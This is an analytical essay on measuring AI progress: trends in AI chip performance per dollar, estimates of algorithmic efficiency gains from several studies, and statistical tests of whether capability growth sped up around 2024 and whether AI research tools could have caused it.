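Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 and its GB200 in 2024. The table shows their peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The H100's fastest number format uses 8 bits and the GB200's uses 4; the 4-bit speed is an estimate from the halving rule. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the GB200 delivers about 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar and 2.5 times its performance, so it must cost about 1.4 times as much.

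| Number format | H100 | GB200 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest on each chip | 1,980 | about 10,000 | 5.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 19-bit, matrix units | 490 | 1,200 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 32-bit, no matrix units | 67 | 90 | 1.3 times | 0.9 times |

The fivefold gain in speed falls to a factor of 2.5 when both chips use 16 bits. The GB200 has two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so each piece is only about 1.3 times as fast as the H100's. In 32-bit arithmetic, a dollar buys slightly less speed than before.

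The same two chips can therefore support a claim of rapid progress or of decline. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit speed, which misses most of designers' recent work. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, 32-bit speed rose about 8.6 times while the price rose 5.5 times, so 32-bit performance per dollar grew by only 5% a year. The 39% in the first table comes from a wider set of chips, including consumer graphics cards. A series that uses each chip's fastest format overstates progress, because it counts a rough 4-bit calculation as equal to a precise one.

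Epoch AI's spending-weighted series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations count the same as 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations, and halving the number of bits doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance. This only partly removes the effect of smaller number formats. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic, and its 16-bit speed is about 130 times that of the P100, but Epoch AI puts it at roughly 200 times the P100. The remaining factor of 1.5 presumably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia sped up separately. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers the growth rate fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly data from 49% to about 40% a year.

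These are all peak speeds from specification sheets. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI cites estimates that AI training uses between 20% and 70% of the peak. Software that gets a chip closer to its peak, including software written by AI, doesn't change any figure in the tables.

### Purchase price, manufacturing cost and rent

Performance per dollar also depends on whose costs are counted. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI's series uses the price customers paid, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so the series uses what those companies pay to obtain them. Google's TPU v6e is about 7% slower than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, yet it delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar in the series. Google's design may well be cheaper, but Epoch AI cautions that its method makes these chips look like better value than they would at the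 price an outside buyer would probably pay.

A different Epoch AI calculation includes the server around the chip. It divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia machine by eight and adjusts for inflation with an index for the data industry. If networking equipment gets cheaper more slowly than chips, this method gives a slower trend than chip prices alone.

As with older technologies, manufacturing cost reflects engineers' work more closely than price does. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers (processor silicon, packaging, memory and smaller parts) cost about $53 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the chips in the price series. The two totals don't cover exactly the same companies, but they suggest that components make up about a quarter of the price. If competition raised that share to half, performance per dollar would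 nearly double without any change to the chips.

Rent is what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour. It depends on demand and on how many chips are available at the time, so it can rise even for an old chip. It also includes electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Purchase prices respond more slowly to changes in supply and demand, and manufacturing costs respond more slowly still, except when components run short.

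### Demand, memory and the rents of 2026

Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's series rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Sales on this scale help pay for the next generation of chips and make it worthwhile to design chips only for AI, so this spending should make the technology improve faster over several years.

In the short run, demand makes chips more expensive. One serious shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor and the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI calls the shortage perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. In December 2025, an executive at Micron, one of the three main makers of this memory, called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and game consoles.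 Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips raised prices in all of these markets in 2025, but doesn't say by how much.

Rents also rose in 2026. In an essay from that spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the price of computing had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four months. He puts the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour. These are a commentator's round figures, not a published price index, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its exact size.

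If the price had kept falling at its old rate, it would have dropped by 11% in those four months. Instead, it ended 46% above that trend. A test that used rents to measure hardware would show chips suddenly getting much worse, even though the chips were the same.

Todd also argues that rents might keep rising, because a chip is worth more to its user when the AI running on it does more valuable work. If one H100 could do the work of a well-paid office worker, companies might pay something like $50 an hour for it. Better algorithms would then raise the price of computing, which would look like a setback in hardware. Todd leaves open whether the rise in rents was the start of this or a temporary effect of popular new coding products.

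The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom, a chipmaker, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, so each chip had about 20% more on average. These figures show that buyers are getting more and better chips, but they don't include prices. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents, and expects the shortage to raise the price of the most capable models.

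During a shortage, a price-based test is biased against finding an acceleration, because sellers can raise their margins and hide even a substantial speed-up in the technology. The bias reverses when the shortage ends. To return to their old path a year after the four-month rise, rents would have to fall by 52% in that year instead of the usual 30%. Performance per dollar would double, and anyone measuring from the peak could mistake this for the effect of AI-designed chips.

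This distortion has little effect on Epoch AI's 49% figure, because the underlying series ends in 2025 and gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole time on sale. With prices fixed this way, extending the same method into 2026 wouldn't show a rise in the price of existing chips.

### Whether AI chips have started to improve faster

The 90% interval of the newest estimate, for 2023–2025, starts at 36% a year, just above the rate of about 32% implied by Epoch AI's long-run doubling time of 2.5 years. The difference could reflect an acceleration, but the two rates use different measures of performance, and Epoch AI describes Blackwell as continuing the long-run pattern.

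Growth since 2023 was also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The fitted line is steep because the series starts while one generation was selling and ends just after the next had taken over. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year.

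On the same bit-weighted measure, the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, an average increase of 47% a year. That is almost the same as the rate since 2023, but growth was uneven. Epoch AI's figures imply growth of 70–80% a year from the P100 to the A100 of 2020, 10–20% a year from the A100 to the H100, and about 44% a year from the H100 to the GB300. The ranges depend on how one adjusts the A100's price for inflation. Growth from the P100 to the A100 was fast partly because the P100 had no matrix units.

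The hardware series shows no acceleration over the whole period. Progress appears to speed up with Blackwell if the series starts in 2020, but to slow after AI tools entered chip design if it starts in 2016. Neither result is good evidence about AI, because both mostly reflect when Nvidia released its major redesigns.

A modest acceleration could still go undetected. If growth in performance per dollar rose from 32% to 49% a year, performance per dollar would be about 1.4 times higher after three years than at the old rate. Even if AI chip prices were only as noisy as the historical cost of transistors, the 95% forecast band would allow a factor of 2.4 over the same period, so a difference of 1.4 times would fall within it.

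## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by estimating how much computation the same result takes with older and newer methods. There is no price series for algorithms like those for chips, because algorithms aren't sold by the unit. For AI, researchers have four main ways of making the comparison, and their estimates of efficiency gains range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

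Some estimates are halving times and others are yearly growth factors. If the computation needed for a result halves every h months, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. This factor is 1.7 for a halving time of 16 months, 2.8 for 8 months, and 64 for 2 months.

### Algorithms before AI could help

In many fields, software improved about as fast as hardware long before AI systems could contribute. Grace compared the two in a 2013 survey of six domains, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote her conclusion that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware. For chess and Go, she used published estimates of how much stronger a program gets when its hardware doubles in speed, and credited software with the rest of the improvement. She considered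 her figures optimistic, partly because fields with fast progress attract more attention.

Algorithmic progress has been measured unusually cleanly in mixed-integer programming, which solves planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Companies have sold programs for these problems for decades. Robert Bixby ran successive versions on the same hardware with 1,892 real problems and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. Bixby ran a company that sold such a program, so he had a reason to show progress, but his cut-off of 30,000 seconds per problem made the old versions look faster than they were. A comparison by Koch and colleagues found much slower progress for 2001–2020, with a 50-fold gain from software and a 20-fold gain from hardware.

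*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews that comparison and several others. For example, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran logic-solving programs from 2019 on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems.

Algorithms improve at very different rates, which the averages don't show. Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined over 100 families of algorithms and found that, for problems with a million inputs, 30–43% of them improved faster than hardware, while many others barely improved. Gains were larger on larger problems. For example, a simple method takes about n² steps to sort a list of n items, while quicksort takes about n × log₂(n), making it about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. The measured gain from quicksort can therefore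 grow over time just because people sort longer lists, even though the algorithm was invented decades ago.

### A fixed target

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks by classifying ImageNet photographs. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, measured how cheaply later networks could match it. The target was 79.1% accuracy, where an answer is right if the correct label is among the network's top five guesses. They trained later networks from public code, stopped counting once a network reached the target, and calculated

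training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes,

where a pass is one run through the whole training collection.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute to train to the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012. It took 22 times fewer passes over the training data, and each pass took half the operations. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

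The result depends on seemingly minor details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly training adjusts a network. This often let newer networks reach the target with 2–4 times less compute, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

The measured rate also depends on the target. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, halved every 17 months, but OpenAI's summary of the study lists much faster gains on other tasks. In translation, the Transformer (the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models) matched an older system with 61 times less compute after three years, a gain of 3.9 times a year. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, matched its predecessor at Go with 8 times less compute after one year.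 Each of these faster rates comes from comparing only two systems, so they are weaker evidence of a trend.

Measuring efficiency in dollars would have shown a much larger gain. In DAWNBench, a public contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the operations needed for that accuracy. The cost also fell because cloud computing became cheaper and contestants used the chips better.

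With a fixed target, each record belongs to a particular network, so readers can look up how its designers found it. Hernandez and Brown credit part of the 44-fold gain to architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts. Automated search was therefore already improving AI algorithms before language models could write research code. The 44-fold figure counts only the compute for the final training run, not for the search. It also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods, and the method can't measure progress on a task until some system has done it.

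### Fitted scaling laws

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated progress by fitting one formula to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012–2023. Most of the evaluations were already published, and the team did not retrain old models. The evaluations measured loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Loss is a penalty for poor predictions, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next.

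They started from a scaling law, a formula relating loss to the size of a training run:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better algorithms, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y:

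N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)).

A model from a later year then performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so better algorithms make effective compute grow at an annual rate of a + d even if N and D stay the same. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(a + d) years, which is 0.69 years, or 8.3 months, if a + d is 1.

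The first version of the paper gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the conference version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times. Their preferred formula alone gave 6.1 months, or 3.9 times a year.

The interval is wide partly because computing budgets grew while algorithms improved, which makes it hard to tell how much each lowered the loss. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but the data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the way models enter such data sets may bias the result, because larger models also tend to be more efficient, and that correcting for this could shrink the estimated gain about tenfold.

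The formula attributes to the calendar everything that the size of a training run doesn't explain. Better text, better methods and bigger research teams all end up in a and d, and AI assistance would too. However, the data end in 2023, before AI tools wrote much of the code at AI companies. The estimate is therefore mostly a baseline trend, although a very imprecise one. (For the same reason, the method has little power to detect a change of pace.)

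### Benchmark indices

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor test of skills that developers add after the main training run, such as solving a problem step by step. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure these skills better. But models soon get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, so no single benchmark can track progress over a long period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

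score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is a slope specific to the benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common.

They then related capability to training compute F_m:

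C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b.

Here, b represents the quality of the algorithms, and k measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that share the same training recipe, so that differences in capability come from compute alone. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

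The weakest part of the estimate is k. The three model families give values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which correspond to efficiency gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives 20 but found no good reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, so the conversion from capability to compute depends on twelve models from one company.

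Following the models with the highest b instead of the most capable models gave a higher figure, about 9 times a year. A small model can have excellent algorithms without being among the most capable.

A benchmark index can cover models built after AI coding tools became common, so it could detect an acceleration. But it also rises when developers use better data, hire more researchers or let models reason for longer, so the index alone can't show how much of a rise comes from AI assistance.

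### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) first tests individual inventions by ablation, which means replacing one component of a modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

Most inventions saved little computation. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87.

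The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made since 2017. Based on separate measurements of the changes, efficiency would have fallen by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Part of a new component's apparent value comes from the rest of the system being designed around it.

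Altogether, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that the experiments couldn't test raised the total to about 76 times, far below the 22,000 times estimated from the fitted scaling laws.

Scale explains most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

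- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster and its advantage grows as compute increases. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain from LSTMs to early Transformers is a factor of 352.

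The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to this rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10¹⁹ operations but cuts it by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²².

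These two changes contribute a factor of about 1,300 to a total gain of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, that is 88% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute. MIT FutureTech, which produced the paper, put the share at 91% in its summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to the 2025 frontier of 2 × 10²³ operations. The share is higher at larger scales because the savings from the other inventions stay roughly constant.

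Both percentages depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The 88% applies to tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest experiments used, and the 91% to about 15 times more than that. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly tried with large LSTMs. The calculation for Chinchilla scaling assumes that developers followed each rule, which is unclear for many models. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all of these sensitivity tests.

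Progress was much slower for small models. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

Ablation is, at least in principle, the most useful of the four methods for isolating AI's contribution, because it gives each invention a value, and historical records can show whether people or an AI system came up with it. Human researchers published both of the scale-dependent changes, in 2017 and 2022. But the study covers only published inventions up to 2023, so it would miss anything an AI system has since discovered inside a company. It also doesn't measure AI's help with the many failed experiments that come before a successful one.

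### One history, two rates

Because of scale dependence, the rate of progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Suppose a developer trains a new model every year with the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which each word passes through only part of the network. The developer's training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

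They put the value of mixture of experts at a factor of 2 over an ordinary Transformer, regardless of scale. To compare the models with LSTMs, set the two fitted losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute:

C_LSTM = 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C_Transformer^1.39.

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the compute an LSTM would need to match it by about 24, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. The table shows the measured efficiency of the developer's models relative to each reference.

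| Year | Training compute (operations) | Gain over an ordinary Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2 | 10,400 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²² | 2 | 18,000 |

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. For the same models, both zero progress relative to an ordinary Transformer and 73% a year relative to an LSTM are correct (Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives about 63%).

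Higher spending on compute can also make algorithmic progress appear to accelerate. If the developer's compute grew by a factor of 5 a year instead of 4.1, the measured gain over an LSTM would grow by 87% a year, even with no new algorithmic ideas. A test of AI's contribution should therefore compare old and new algorithms at the same scale, preferably with a recent reference algorithm.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

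*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x per year for published estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things.

Estimates differ in whether they cover only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, or the whole process of making a model. The fitted scaling laws and the ablations cover pre-training. Benchmark scores also benefit from later training, including training that teaches a model to reason at length. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. These models use much more computation to answer each question, but a measure based on training compute leaves this out, so the whole gain looks like better algorithms.

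Estimates also differ in whether they track frontier models, the most capable of their time, or catch-up models, which match a level others reached earlier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to split differences in scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark among training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model.

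Shared progress raised algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 11. For catch-up models, the compute used by the smallest model to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by almost 8,000 when smaller developers were included. If these falls took about two years, the rates are roughly 7 and 90 times a year.

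The 8,000-fold fall is a poor guide to what a typical developer could do, because it compares an early model with the most efficient of hundreds of later ones. Even within one company, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. A search for the smallest model that passes a threshold will pick out exceptional models, including ones that developers tuned for similar questions.

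Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which probably overstates compute's share at the true frontier. Their frontier starts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although OpenAI's more capable GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and ends with GPT-4.5. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the Llama model and GPT-4.5, whereas at Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year it would have grown by a factor of about 13. Ho, Denain and colleagues follow different models, and all those that advanced their frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which GPT-4.5 is not. Their figures imply that better algorithms alone would deliver about 0.3 of the 0.55 points by which frontier capability rises each year.

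### Data and distillation as algorithmic progress

Better training text lowers the compute needed for a given result, just as a better algorithm does. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues can't separate the two, because D_eff grows both when the text improves and when models learn more from the same text. Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their total of 3,360. They cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while one newer collection's creators claimed a tenfold gain. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued that pre-training progress comes mostly from data. If they are right, studies that test only changes to the network and its training procedure miss most of the recent gains.

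Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, raises a further accounting problem. Suppose a large model trained with 10²⁵ operations generates the training text for a small one. The small model is trained with 10²³ operations and performs as well as an older model trained with 10²⁴. If only the small model's own training is counted, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. If the large model's training is included, the small model took about ten times as much compute as the older one. When many small models learn from the same large one, the fairest figure lies in between.

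Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's own parameters and training text, which leaves out the compute used for a teacher model. They list teacher models among the possible reasons some developers seem so efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Catch-up models can learn from stronger models that already exist, which frontier models can rarely do, so distillation raises catch-up rates more than frontier rates.

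Distillation also makes it harder to define AI's contribution. Taken literally, its gains are due to AI, because they come from training on a larger model's outputs. But the larger model only supplies training data and does no research. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research should count distillation separately, or growth in model-written text could be mistaken for growth in the research AI systems do.

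### The estimates side by side

The table converts the estimates into yearly factors. The ranges are not directly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others come from varying an assumption.

| Source | What stays fixed | Years | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
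| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2023–2024 | about 3.5 | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Capability index | to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from a major developer | MMLU-Pro score | 2023–2025 | about 7 | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best algorithms | Capability index | to 2025 | 9 | 3–40 |
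| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from any developer | MMLU-Pro score | 2023–2025 | about 90 | none given |

Other publications from 2026 mostly reuse these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2- to 6-fold improvement per year, based on a study from 2024. *From AGI to ASI* uses 3-fold as a conservative figure and mentions the newer estimate of 6-fold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For models that anyone can download, better algorithms lowered the price by a factor of about 3 a year and better hardware by a factor of about 1.3. The paper takes the similarity between the algorithmic figure and the pre-training estimate of 2.7 a year as a sign that the two measurements agree. This is some reassurance, but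 the price is for running a model, while the pre-training estimate is for training one, and the price trend depended strongly on the score chosen.

For pre-training alone, an improvement of 2–3 times a year seems the most reasonable estimate, and it fits the evidence that the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by about 2.5 times a year. For the whole process at the frontier, 6 times a year is plausible but very uncertain. The higher figure also counts later training and reasoning, so the gap between the two is not evidence that AI has sped up research. Estimates from the same method in different years would be better evidence, provided the scale and the reference algorithm stay the same.

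All of these estimates rely on published results or on models that outsiders can test. AI companies could measure their own progress much more precisely by training old and new methods side by side at several scales. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns in their analysis.

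## Testing whether AI progress has changed pace

Outsiders don't have the companies' internal measurements, so they have to look for a change of pace in public records. They can do this in three ways, and each relies on an assumption they can't confirm from those records.

### Three designs and their assumptions

The simplest test extends the old trend and checks whether recent results depart from it, as the random-walk bands do for prices. It assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, but progress could have slowed as research got harder or sped up as budgets and staff grew. A result outside the band shows that something changed, but not whether AI caused it.

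Another method is to look for a structural break and compare its date with when AI tools became good enough to matter. This assumes that nothing else important changed at about the same time. The analyst also needs a rough estimate of how long the tools take to affect public results. An engineer who gets a better coding tool in January may finish an experiment sooner in February, but the benefit becomes public only after the company has trained and released a model that uses the result. A break caused by AI tools should therefore come some months after the tools, and the tools can't have started a break that came before them.

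The remaining design compares a technology whose researchers use AI heavily with one whose researchers hardly use it. If both used to improve by 30% a year, and the first now improves by 45% while the second still improves by 30%, the estimated effect of AI is 15 percentage points. The comparison removes the effects of anything that changes both rates equally, such as a recession. It assumes that without AI research tools, both rates would have changed by the same amount, and that AI doesn't affect the comparison technology in some other way.

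Computer memory has price records going back decades, but it is a poor comparison for AI chips because AI companies now buy enough memory to affect its price. Suppose AI chips gain 40% in computation per dollar every year, both before and after their designers get AI tools. Suppose also that memory per dollar used to grow by 15% a year and now shrinks by 20% because AI companies outbid other buyers. The gap widens from 25 to 60 percentage points. An analyst comparing the two would credit AI tools with 35 points of extra progress, although engineers in both industries were working at the same pace as before.

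Physical measures, such as bits per square millimetre of chip, avoid the price problem, but they still include the effect of the extra research money that high prices bring to memory makers.

### The breaks of 2024

The best-documented tests look for a structural break in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for one in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark scores. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the formula behind the index is right, each extra point requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Steady exponential progress would therefore add a constant number of points per year, and acceleration would increase that number.

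Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors. The best date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Repeating the fit on randomly resampled sets of models gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

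In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, 127. At the old rate, the record would have reached about 141 by November 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month.

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, measures that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better by 13.5 to 1 on AIC and by 5.7 to 1 on BIC, which penalises them more heavily. In the resampled data, it scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

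The evidence is probably weaker than those ratios suggest. If shocks accumulate, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, a series with a constant underlying rate will often appear to change pace. Successive records also depend on each other, since each has to beat the last.

A test for a single break may also miss the true shape of an acceleration, which could be more gradual, as Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* addresses this by fitting several curves, including a hyperbola, and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions for those three.

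One of the three was METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In the data Epoch AI used, it rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 109 to 1,225 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that growth became 40% faster after October 2024.

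*METR Time Horizons*, a post based on METR's revised task set, reports a larger change, from growth of about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times a year since. The doubling time fell from about 7.6 months to 3.6, so the rate roughly doubled. Both analyses found that growth sped up, but their estimates of the increase differ because they split the series at different dates and use different versions of the data.

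Neither series had clearly slowed by late 2026. In a newer fit, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends. The increase since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 works out to about 19 points a year, but this rate depends heavily on that one model. Time horizons have become less useful for detecting changes. The best measured model had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

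### What a bend in an index can mean

The ECI can rise faster because of more training compute, better data, larger research teams or longer reasoning, as well as better algorithms. Growth in time horizons also reflects a combination of these causes. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons historically both grew by 3–4 times a year, which makes it hard to tell how much of the growth in horizons came from compute alone.

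If training compute grew steadily through the break in April 2024, the other sources of growth must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose that before the break better algorithms supplied 0.30 of every 0.55 points of growth, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, and that compute's contribution stayed constant. For the index to grow 1.85 times as fast, the algorithmic part would have to grow about 2.6 times as fast. Some of that speedup probably came from spending more computation on each answer.

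The bend could also come from how the ECI spaces its scores. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring capability, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Another reasonable spacing might straighten the line. However, time horizons are measured in minutes, a natural unit, and their trend bends too, so the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

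### Why AI tools did not start the 2024 speed-up

The ECI break came too early for AI coding tools to have caused it. The models available in April 2024 could do very little research. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the best had time horizons of 6 to 9 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes that June. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, became much more capable in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 reached 86 minutes. At Anthropic, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of approved code as late as January 2025.

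Even August 2024, the latest date in Epoch AI's interval for the break, is too early. The mismatch is even larger because researchers must have done the work behind the faster models well before those models came out.

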